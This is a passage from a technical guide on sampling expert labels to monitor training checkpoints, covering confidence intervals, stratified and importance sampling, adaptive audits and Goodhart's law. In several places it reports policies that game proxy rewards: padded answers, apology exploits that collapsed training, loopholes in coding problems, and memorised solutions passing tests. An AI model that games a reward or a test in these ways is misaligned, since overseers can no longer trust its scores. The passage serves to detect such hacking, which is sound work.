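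The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the approximation by using exact binomial probabilities. If k of n outputs fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a sample of n would have k or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would have k or more failures only 2.5% of the time, or zero if k is zero. For two failures in 200, the interval is 0.1% to 3.6%. For none in 200, it is 0 to 1.8%. That upper limit is higher than the rule of three's 1.5% because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, while the rule allows 5%.

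Exact intervals are just as useful when a small sample gives a striking result. METR's reviewers found that none of 15 code changes was fit to merge. If those 15 were a random sample, the exact interval for the mergeable share would extend up to 22%.

A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it is wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend two alternatives for small samples. One is the Wilson interval, which keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, also prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson. In their simulations with 100 questions and a wide range of true accuracies, the usual 95% intervals contained the truth 92.5%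 of the time, while Wilson intervals came close to their stated level. For two failures in 200, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%. Its upper limit matches the Clopper–Pearson one, so either method will do for deciding whether a failure could be common.

### Seeing a failure, estimating its rate and detecting a rise

A sample large enough to find a failure may be too small to measure how common it is. If a failure occurs in 1% of outputs, 299 labels give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That can be enough if the developers only want an example to investigate. But if they find one failure in 299, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%, which tells them very little about the rate.

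The developers want to estimate the rate with a margin of error of half a percentage point, or 0.005. Rearranging the formula for the margin gives n = 1.96²p(1 − p)/0.005², or about 1,500 labels. That sample would contain about 15 failures, which is enough for the normal approximation to be a fair guide for planning, but the final interval should still be exact.

Detecting that the rate has doubled, from 1% to 2%, takes more labels again, because both checkpoints contribute error. The formula for comparing two means becomes

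n = (1.96 + 0.84)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. This gives about 2,300 labels at each checkpoint, more than the example's budget for all ten. For a failure ten times rarer, all three tasks take about ten times as many labels: 2,995 to see it once, 15,400 to estimate its rate to within half its value, and 23,500 at each checkpoint to detect a doubling.

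Random sampling becomes impractical, even with automatic marking, at the low failure rates that matter for a widely used system. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes ten million samples. On one family of mathematics problems, two models that both scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Telling them apart with random samples would take more than 50,000 labels for each model, by the formula for comparing two rates. Failures in these experiments were concentrated on a few inputs. On another family of problems, 82% of one model's failures occurred when a particular fraction in the question was 2/7. Kim and colleagues therefore sampled such inputs more heavily and corrected for the imbalance, which in the best case reduced the number of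 model runs by a factor of 156.

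## Choosing outputs to label: stratified, weighted and adversarial samples

In a random sample, most labels go to ordinary outputs, which is wasteful if the developers already have some idea where the failures are. They could instead divide the outputs into groups and label some groups more heavily (stratified sampling), give each output its own chance of selection (importance sampling), or search for bad outputs by any means that works (adversarial sampling). If they know how likely each output was to enter the sample, they can correct for the uneven selection and still estimate the failure rate for the whole checkpoint. An adversarial search doesn't provide those probabilities, so it can show that a failure exists but not how common it is.

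### Stratified sampling

A stratum is a group of outputs that the developers sample separately, for example all the answers on one topic. Suppose stratum h makes up a share W_h of the checkpoint's outputs, and experts label n_h outputs drawn at random from it, with a mean score of ȳ_h. The estimate for the whole checkpoint is

Σ W_h ȳ_h,

and its variance is

Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h,

where σ_h is the standard deviation of gold scores inside the stratum. Differences between strata add nothing to this variance, because the developers know each stratum's share exactly and do not leave it to the luck of the draw.

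The simplest plan is proportional allocation, in which a stratum with 5% of the outputs gets 5% of the labels. It usually improves estimates of average quality only a little. In the ten-checkpoint example, suppose a suspicious 5% of outputs score 0.3 lower on average than the rest. The difference between the two strata accounts for 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3², or about 0.004, of a total variance of 0.0625, so proportional allocation needs about 7% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision.

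Neyman allocation gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of labels. It makes n_h, the number of labels in stratum h, proportional to W_hσ_h, the stratum's size times its standard deviation. One more label in stratum h reduces the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h², so under this allocation the reduction is equal in every stratum. If it were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there would improve the estimate.

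Allocating labels by Neyman's rule can save many of them when developers want to estimate a failure rate. Suppose the suspicious stratum holds 5% of outputs and 20% of them fail, while 0.1% of the rest fail, for an overall rate of 1.1%. The standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.032, and multiplying them by the strata's shares of outputs gives 0.020 and 0.030. The rule splits the 200 labels in proportion to these products, so 80 go to the suspicious stratum and 120 to the rest. The standard error is 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.74 for a simple random sample, which would need more than four times as many labels to match it.

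The calculation depends on knowing the failure rate in the large stratum. The table shows what happens to several plans if that rate is 1% instead of 0.1%, which raises the overall rate to 1.95%.

| How the 200 labels are split | Standard error if 0.1% of the large stratum fails | Standard error if 1% of it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.74 points | 0.98 points |
| 10 suspicious, 190 other | 0.67 points | 0.93 points |
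| 80 suspicious, 120 other | 0.35 points | 0.89 points |
| 180 suspicious, 20 other | 0.69 points | 2.1 points |

Developers could easily end up with the last of these plans. Suppose they run a small pilot and see no failures in the large stratum. The estimated standard deviation there is then zero, so Neyman's formula gives that stratum no labels. They keep 20 labels there as a precaution and put 180 in the suspicious stratum.

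If 1% of the large stratum fails, it contains 475 failures, almost as many as the 500 in the suspicious stratum. But there is an 82% chance that a sample of 20 labels includes none of them. The developers would then estimate the overall failure rate at about 1.0%, with an apparent standard error of 0.15 points, when the true rate is nearly twice as high. If one of the 20 labels is a failure, it represents a twentieth of the large stratum and adds 4.75 points, raising the estimate to almost three times the true rate. More than 99% of the estimate's variance comes from the large stratum, which the developers thought was safe.

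Setting a minimum number of labels for every stratum limits this problem, as does using an exact interval for each stratum instead of a standard error of zero. If 20 labels from the large stratum show no failures, a failure rate of nearly 14% there is still plausible. Labels from earlier checkpoints can help decide how many labels each stratum gets, but only roughly, because training may move failures into outputs that used to be safe.

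Dividing labels between strata to best estimate the failure rate can make other estimates less precise. If gold scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25 in both strata, putting 80 labels in the smaller stratum widens the margin of error on average quality from ±0.035 to ±0.043.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same idea to single outputs. Let p(x) be the chance of drawing output x in a simple random sample, and q(x) its chance under a distribution that the developers choose, known as the proposal. They draw n outputs from the proposal, and experts give each one a score y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

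(1/n) Σ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

An output that is five times as likely as usual to be selected counts for a fifth as much. This weighting makes the estimate right on average for any sampling distribution that gives every failing output some chance of selection.

The ideal proposal draws each output in proportion to p(x)y(x), so it draws only failures. Every weight p(x)/q(x) then equals the true failure rate, and a single label would give that rate exactly. The developers would have to know every failure in advance to build this proposal, so in practice they use an imperfect predictor of failures, such as a detector for suspicious phrases.

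A misleading predictor can be worse than no predictor. Suppose the proposal gives some outputs a hundredth of their usual chance of being sampled. If one of them is sampled and is a failure, its weight of 100 adds 50 percentage points to a failure rate estimated from 200 labels. Usually none of them is sampled, so the estimate and its apparent standard error are both too low.

A defensive mixture prevents such extreme weights by drawing some of the sample in the ordinary way:

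q̃(x) = (1 − λ)q(x) + λp(x).

Since q̃(x) is never less than λp(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the largest weight is 10, and one surprising failure among 200 labels adds at most 5 percentage points to the estimate. For rare failures, the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of a simple random sample. A developer who sets λ to 0.5 therefore risks roughly doubling the variance if the predictor is useless, but still draws half the labels from the proposal, which helps if the predictor is good.

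Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined importance weighting with stratified sampling. They estimated the error rates of classifiers on six datasets, including breast-cancer records, images of digits and a proprietary set of 342,035 cases. They allocated labels to strata in proportion to size, because estimating each stratum's variance for Neyman's rule would take many labels. Within each stratum, they drew cases in proportion to a power of a score such as the classifier's uncertainty. The datasets already contained the correct classes, and the experiment revealed them only for the selected cases. In practice, people would normally have to provide these labels, and the method reduces the number needed.

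Combining strata and weights greatly reduced the number of labels needed where errors were rare and the score predicted them well. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classifier had a 1% error rate, and 100 labels chosen this way gave about the same precision as 900 random ones, a reduction by a factor of 9.0. Weights alone gave a factor of 7.8, a difference within the simulation error, and strata alone gave no improvement. On the proprietary data, where the error rate was 0.44%, the combination gave a factor of 6.3 at 500 labels. On credit records, where the error rate was 19%, the factor was only 1.4.

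On the breast-cancer data, adding strata also made up for poor weights. Weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling, with a factor of 0.92, and adding strata raised it to 1.65. But on a smaller digits dataset, weights alone reached a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the combination. These figures come from strata and exponents selected from a larger grid, so developers who have to choose them without seeing the results may do worse. They may do better if they can label in rounds. On MNIST, a method that revised its weights after each batch of labels reached a factor of 12.8 at 1,400 labels, compared with 9.3 for the fixed combination.

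All of this work was on classifiers, which produce a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. For long written answers, developers would have to find their own predictor of failure. They could try the proxy score or a judge's uncertainty, but a policy that has learned to exploit the proxy may fail where the proxy score is high.

### Very rare failures

Importance sampling has made its largest gains on failures that occur once in thousands of outputs. In the language-model experiments, however, a program identifies the failures, so the methods save computation rather than expert time.

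Kim and colleagues knew the correct answers to their mathematics problems. They learned a proposal over ten rounds by drawing names and numbers for a problem at random, noting which values led to wrong answers, and making those values more likely in the next round. They then estimated the failure rate with a defensive mixture, with λ set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The best-case saving of 156 times came from one problem template, with a majority vote over 16 attempts at each question, and fell to about 83 times when λ was 0.5. With a vote over four attempts, the saving on that template almost vanished because random slips spread the failures across many inputs. There was also hardly any saving on a different template, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time.

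Most of the other savings were more than twofold, but they are for the best of the settings whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. Kim and colleagues could check how often the intervals did so because they had run the models on the whole range of inputs, but developers who meet a new kind of failure cannot make this check.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied failures that vary between attempts at the same prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

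To estimate how often this happens with fewer attempts, they sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They could keep these weights manageable by mixing the two models' probabilities for each next word, or by returning to the original model after the first few words, so that the probabilities of the remaining words cancel out of the ratio. Mixing word by word limits the weights less tightly than a defensive mixture over whole outputs, because each word can contribute a factor of up to 1/λ and the factors multiply.

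The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct attempts would have had only a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer. However, the comparison left out every request for which 10,000 direct attempts produced nothing harmful, so nobody has checked the smallest estimates in this way.

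A fine-tuned language model judged which answers were harmful. Replacing it with experts would be impractical, since they would have to label 156,500 answers (500 for each of 313 requests). The method also needs access to the weights of the model being evaluated, which developers have for their own checkpoints.

Checkpoints can also help estimate rare failure rates. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz compared a model before and after training that made a failure rarer. At each word, they took the difference between the two models' log-probabilities and used it to push the trained model back past its starting point, until the failure became common. In their main example, the model writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. One version pushed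 far in this direction failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts.

The number of these failures gives the failure rate at that amplification, and how much their probabilities change when the amplification changes slightly gives the slope of the log failure rate. Extrapolating along this slope gives an estimate of the real model's failure rate. The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same, so Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure took a single form. Extrapolation was safer for longer functions, which could fail in ways that the amplified model did not always reproduce.

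Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method could estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000. A fixed program supplied the labels, but experts could label 1,000 outputs for one important failure. The study covered failures that training had suppressed. To study a failure that training encourages, developers would presumably have to amplify in the opposite direction, which has not been tested.

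Experts who label amplified outputs read text that the real policy would almost never produce. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this by generating everything with the original model. They start many answers at once, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by signs in the model's activations that a failure may follow. They copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They then estimate the failure rate by adding up the weights of the answers that failed. Poor grouping makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the definition of failure changes, they can rescore the same answers.

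| Study | What decided whether an output failed | Reported result | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsigli and Lopez de Haro | Correct classes in existing datasets | Precision of 1.4 to 9.3 times as many random labels | Human labels |
| Kim and colleagues | Known answers to mathematics problems | Between no saving and 156 times fewer model runs | Model runs |
| Angell and colleagues | A language model acting as judge | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | Machine-scored answers |
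| Reichherzer and colleagues | A fixed program | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three | Machine-labelled outputs |
| Liu and colleagues | An automatic score with a threshold | More efficient than direct sampling | Machine-scored answers |

When a machine scores the outputs, the result is an estimate of how often the machine flags them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 cannot measure a true failure rate of one in 10,000, however many answers it scores. It also cannot count failures it does not recognise, and those matter most in a spot check.

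An estimate of zero also needs care. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate the chance that a given word would be the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers. The true chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the word and so returned zero. A method can return zero most of the time and still be right on average if it occasionally returns a figure that is much too high. They also found that the best method depended on how errors were penalized. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

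### Adversarial search

In an adversarial search, people or programs look for failures wherever they seem likely, often by rewording a prompt or following up an odd answer. One confirmed failure shows that the policy can fail in that way and gives the developers an example to investigate, but the search doesn't measure how often the policy fails. If testers look at 60 outputs they chose and find 12 failures, the 20% reflects their skill at finding failures as well as the policy's tendency to produce them. Weighting cannot correct for this, because nobody knows how likely the testers were to choose each output.

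Small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a search finds. Angell and colleagues used another model to produce 25 innocent rewordings of each harmful request. They estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes once in 5,000 attempts, and to the worst rewording of it 45% of the time. The overall rate users would see depends on how often they use each wording, so neither estimate alone gives it.

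Developers often test a system on only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each case based on earlier results and stopping when they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what conclusions such a search can support. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, such as 5%, and has average performance below a threshold, such as 85% correct. At each step the auditor chooses a group, draws a random input from it and gets a label for that input.

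The audit tests two claims. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the auditor has found evidence of one. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m labels and keep choosing failing groups from then on. Rejecting this second claim means the system has passed this particular audit.

The test of the model's null uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the auditor can inspect at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. Suppose the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the chosen groups are 60% correct rather than 85%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and each correct one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the groups really are 85% correct, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The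 auditor can therefore stop and declare a failure mode as soon as the stake reaches 20. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to get there, and if the groups are in fact 60% correct, it takes roughly 16 labels on average.

The auditor can change strategy after every label, because each bet is made before its label is known. The auditor's null hypothesis is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject it more often than the test's false-alarm rate until the auditor has used m labels, since the auditor might still find something. After that, a run of good results in the auditor's chosen groups counts as evidence that the search has failed.

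One experiment tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. It simulated a system that answered at least 85% of biology and physics questions correctly but did worse in chemistry, and repeated each test 100 times with up to 250 labels. An automatic auditor that learned from each label found the weakness more often than fixed sampling plans did. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 labels. The fixed plans often passed systems that had the weakness. Such a pass means only that this auditor did not find a failure mode, but it is easily mistaken for a sign that there is none. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so the weakness was much easier to find than one affecting 5% of inputs would be.

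Their second experiment used human labels. A language-model system had extracted information on 28 topics, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of the 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by topic. With the threshold at 83%, the learning auditor concentrated on the weak topics without access to each item's topic. It needed fewer labels to detect a failure mode than any other auditor except one that was given the weak topics in advance. The experiment reused existing annotations, but the auditor would also reduce the number of new expert labels needed.

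The definition of a failure mode is very broad, because any set of inputs can be a group. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, the inputs it gets wrong form a group with 0% accuracy. When a group must contain at least 5% of inputs and the accuracy threshold is 83%, any such system that is wrong on more than 0.85% of inputs has a failure mode. The clinical system disagreed with annotators on 12% of items, so it would meet this definition before the audit began. Rejecting the model's null hypothesis is still informative about the search, because the auditor had to predict where the system was weak before seeing each label.

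Zhou and colleagues also prove that passing the audit is equivalent to having no failure mode if the auditor has an unlimited budget and is certain to eventually find any that exists. A real spot check meets neither condition, so developers who report a pass should say who searched, how they searched and how many labels they used.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A targeted sample can support a limited claim about a whole set. In February 2026 OpenAI published a review of 138 of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed to solve them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark has this flaw. METR measured the opposite error on the same benchmark, where tests passed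 code that maintainers would not accept.

The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, so the sample shows only that at least 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, have flawed tests. Applying 59.4% to all 500 would be wrong because OpenAI chose problems that models failed. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they are overrepresented among those problems. Assuming that the other 362 problems are sound would also be wrong, because OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers the official solution can pass even an unfair test.

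A small random sample of the 362 unreviewed problems would turn the lower bound into an estimate. Every reviewed problem already has a label, so that stratum adds no sampling error. If reviewers examined 60 of the unreviewed problems at random and found flawed tests in six, they would estimate 36 flawed problems among the 362 and about 118 in the whole benchmark. That is 24%, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

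### Splitting the labels

A spot check during training needs both random and targeted samples. In the ten-checkpoint example, it is reasonable to draw 150 of the 200 labels at random from the whole checkpoint and 50 from the suspicious stratum. This widens the margin of error on average quality only from ±0.035 to ±0.040. If 10% of the suspicious outputs fail and all other outputs are sound, the 50 targeted labels have a 99.5% chance of including a failure, compared with 63% for 200 labels drawn at random.

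Random labels can catch failures that nobody predicted. Training rewards anything that raises the proxy score, including tricks that the developers did not foresee when they defined the strata. If a new fault appears in 1% of all outputs, 150 random labels have a 78% chance of including it, not much less than the 87% for 200. If all 200 labels go to the suspicious stratum and the fault lies entirely outside that stratum, the chance is zero. Random labels also let the developers compare checkpoints fairly, because the selection method stays the same even when the developers' suspicions change.

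If the 50 targeted outputs are a random draw from their stratum, the developers can combine all 200 labels by averaging the scores within each stratum, whichever draw the outputs came from, and then weighting the two averages by 0.05 and 0.95. The plan amounts to a defensive mixture with λ = 0.75, so no label can have more than 1.33 times its ordinary weight.

If testers choose the 50 outputs by searching for failures, their findings should be left out of every average and kept in a separate list of confirmed failures. Developers can still use that list to plan the next check. If a simple detector can pick out one of the faults, developers can make the outputs it flags a stratum at the next checkpoint, then label random outputs inside and outside that stratum to estimate how common the fault is.

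## Checking the highest-scoring outputs

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the outputs that score highest today are a rough guide to what the policy will write later. A random sample of 200 outputs, the number that experts label at each checkpoint in the ten-checkpoint example, contains only about two from the top 1% by proxy score. If the developers stratify the sample by proxy score, experts can read many more of these outputs and find out whether a higher score still means better quality.

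### Goodhart's law and its four types

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: a high proxy score is partly luck, so choosing high scores also chooses errors in their favour.
- Extremal: selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal, and the link fails there.
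- Causal: someone raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal, as when a teacher alters grades.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of these types. Extremal Goodhart occurs if longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, but the policy goes beyond the lengths found there, where longer answers are no longer better. In causal Goodhart, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding raises the score without adding information.

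Regressional Goodhart is the simplest to calculate. Let the proxy score be U = G + ε, where G is gold quality and ε is an independent error. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are σ_G² and σ_ε². To find the average quality at a given score, split G into a multiple of U and a remainder, G = bU + R, and choose b so that R has no covariance with U. The covariance of G and U is σ_G², because the error is independent of quality, and the variance of U is σ_G² + σ_ε², so b is the ratio of the two. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so R averages zero at every score. The expected quality at score u is therefore

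u·σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ_ε²).

If both variances are 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of outputs average about 3.77 on the proxy. Their average gold quality is half that, 1.88, so half of the apparent gain is error. They are still much better than ordinary outputs, since 1.88 is around the 97th percentile of quality.

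In this model, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores eventually fall as proxy scores rose, so normal, independent error can't be the whole explanation. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the rest. Under best-of-n selection, gold scores hardly fell with one choice of gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even though the proxies had similar accuracy.

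*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example with equal variances, this means halving the score. A mapping f fitted at the start of training already includes this correction, so regressional error alone does not create a proxy–gold gap. A gap among the top-scoring outputs means that f fitted badly there from the start or that another type of Goodhart is present.

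### Gold scores by band

To check the top of the range, the developers sort a checkpoint's outputs by proxy score and divide them into bands. They mix random samples from each band, and experts label the outputs without seeing the scores. The developers then plot each band's average gold score against its average calibrated proxy score. At the start of training, the points should lie close to the diagonal where the two are equal. At later checkpoints, a point's vertical distance below the diagonal is the gap between the two scores in that band.

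The table shows what this might look like at checkpoint 6 of the example, where the calibrated proxy averages 0.70 and true quality 0.67.

| Band by proxy score | Share of outputs | Mean calibrated proxy | Mean gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 50th to 80th percentile | 30% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 80th to 95th percentile | 15% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
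| 95th to 99th percentile | 4% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Above about the 95th percentile, a higher score now goes with lower quality. The error on single outputs still has a standard deviation of 0.20, so with 40 labels in each band, each band's gap has a margin of error of about ±0.06. This is enough to establish the large gaps at the top, but not the 0.02 gap in the second band.

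The gap for the whole checkpoint is the sum of the five gaps, each multiplied by its band's share of outputs. That comes to 0.03, within the developers' limit of 0.05. If they averaged all 200 labels without the weights, they would report 0.14, because a fifth of the labels come from 1% of the outputs. The top band's gap of 0.40 is 13 times the average. It is a useful warning about where training may lead, but it should always be reported with the band's share of outputs. Spreading the labels equally across the bands reduces precision only slightly. The weighted average has a margin of about ±0.037, compared with ±0.035 for the average of 200 random gold scores.

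The developers also need labels for top-scoring outputs when they fit the starting curve, f. If they fit it to 200 random outputs, only about two will come from the top 1%, and isotonic regression is flat above the highest score in its data. A gap found at checkpoint 6 could then be an error that was already present at the start. Adding a few dozen labels for top-scoring outputs at the first checkpoint, weighted to account for the oversampling, reduces this problem. The developers should also keep the original score cut-offs, alongside percentiles recalculated at each checkpoint, so that they can compare the same scores over time.

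Sorting outputs from all prompts together can also mislead. If a reward model learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, its scores can be shifted up or down by a different amount for each prompt. The top band may then contain outputs from prompts that get high scores regardless of answer quality. Ranking several answers within each prompt avoids this.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs. It measures proxy score and quality as ranks from 0 to 1. The policy that best trades a higher proxy score against KL divergence multiplies the probability of an output with proxy rank u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence is only 1.3 nats, but 63% of the policy's outputs come from the tenth that the proxy ranked highest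 before training. If the proxy reverses the order of the top half and gets the rest right, average quality rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 as β shrinks, then falls back to 0.50. Reversing the order of the worst outputs does little harm, because the policy soon stops producing them.

This model can understate the danger because it assumes that every output in the top tenth is good. If the proxy reverses the ranking only within that tenth, then by the same formula quality never falls below 0.90, even under the strongest optimisation. In practice, the top tenth can contain bad outputs that the proxy wrongly scores as excellent.

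### Best-of-n samples as a preview

To anticipate drift further into training, developers can apply best-of-n to the current policy and have experts label a random sample of the winning outputs. Generating the extra outputs takes only computing time. For example, the 50,000 outputs at a checkpoint could be 16 answers to each of 3,125 prompts, and experts might label 50 of the 3,125 winners.

If answers to one prompt vary as much as answers in the whole pool, the bands in the table give a rough estimate of what the experts would find. The highest-scoring of four outputs would have an average gold score of about 0.74, compared with 0.67 for ordinary outputs. The highest-scoring of 64 would average about 0.63, because nearly half of the selected outputs would come from the top 1%. A developer who saw quality rise and then fall like this would have reason to label more outputs from the next checkpoint.

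Performance can start to fall at quite small n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Dubois and colleagues had found performance got worse beyond n = 16 when the preference data had 25% label noise, which is about the level of disagreement among real annotators.

Best-of-n might preview later training because it resembles reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that the two are asymptotically equivalent when training limits the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the curves of gold score against proxy score looked similar for both methods, but reinforcement learning began with a larger proxy–gold gap and then reached a higher peak gold score. Both methods started from the initial policy. No published experiment appears to have labelled best-of-n samples from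 a mid-training checkpoint and compared them with what the policy later produced, so the preview is an inference from these results.

It makes sense to choose n by proxy score, since KL divergence is not comparable between best-of-n and training. In the example, the better of two outputs at checkpoint 6 would score roughly 0.77 on the calibrated proxy, close to the 0.76 that the policy reaches at checkpoint 10. Its gap would be about 0.05, while the gap at checkpoint 10 is 0.10. A preview can underestimate the gap in this way because best-of-n only selects among outputs that the current policy already writes, whereas training can make the policy write new ones. In related work, Wen and colleagues found that a proxy's ability to tell the best outputs from middling ones better predicted results under reinforcement learning, while its ability to tell middling outputs from poor ones better predicted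 results under best-of-n.

A preview also can't show when an exploit will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and noted the step at which at least half of a policy's attempts used one. Some policies took longer to reach that step even though they cheated more often before training. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times when the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts per problem changed. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the median step with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the planned training. The simulator needs an automatic detector for the exploit, so experts would have to find and describe a new exploit before anyone could use the simulator on it.

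Comparing higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones can help experts describe the fault. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates this step by giving a language model groups of answers marked as higher- or lower-scoring and asking it to list flaws that the reward model rewards and that appear only in the higher-scoring answers. The list may be empty. Experts could make the same comparison after they finish labeling, so that knowing which answers scored higher does not influence their labels.

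### When the top band misleads

The quality of the highest-scoring outputs depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the average quality of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, a very high score usually comes from one huge error, so average quality falls back to that of an unselected output as the threshold rises. If the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit. Both results assume that error and quality are independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy values when the error follows a power law with a thicker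 tail than the goal's.

A band of top-scoring outputs can look good overall even when the highest-scoring outputs in it are worthless. In a pool of 50,000, the top 0.01% is only five outputs, and a random sample of 40 from the top 1% has about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Experts can read all five instead of relying on the sample to catch them.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and a search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. They could not search every possible string, and light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

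If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the falls in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal and the proxy is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. At high thresholds, nearly every selected output comes from this noisy range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs with quality near 1 need the least noise to pass the threshold. Either way, average quality stops rising as the threshold increases, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Measuring the proxy's error on ordinary outputs therefore cannot replace labelling the highest-scoring ones.

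Late in training, nearly every output may be in the top band. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this so persistently that training collapsed. When most outputs share one exploit, their scores are nearly the same, so sorting them reveals little. Best-of-n fails for the same reason, since the winner resembles the other outputs. A random sample works well here because most outputs contain the exploit. Bands can also merge when the proxy is a checklist, because excellent and very good answers can easily tie, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The developers should then draw at random from the tied outputs.

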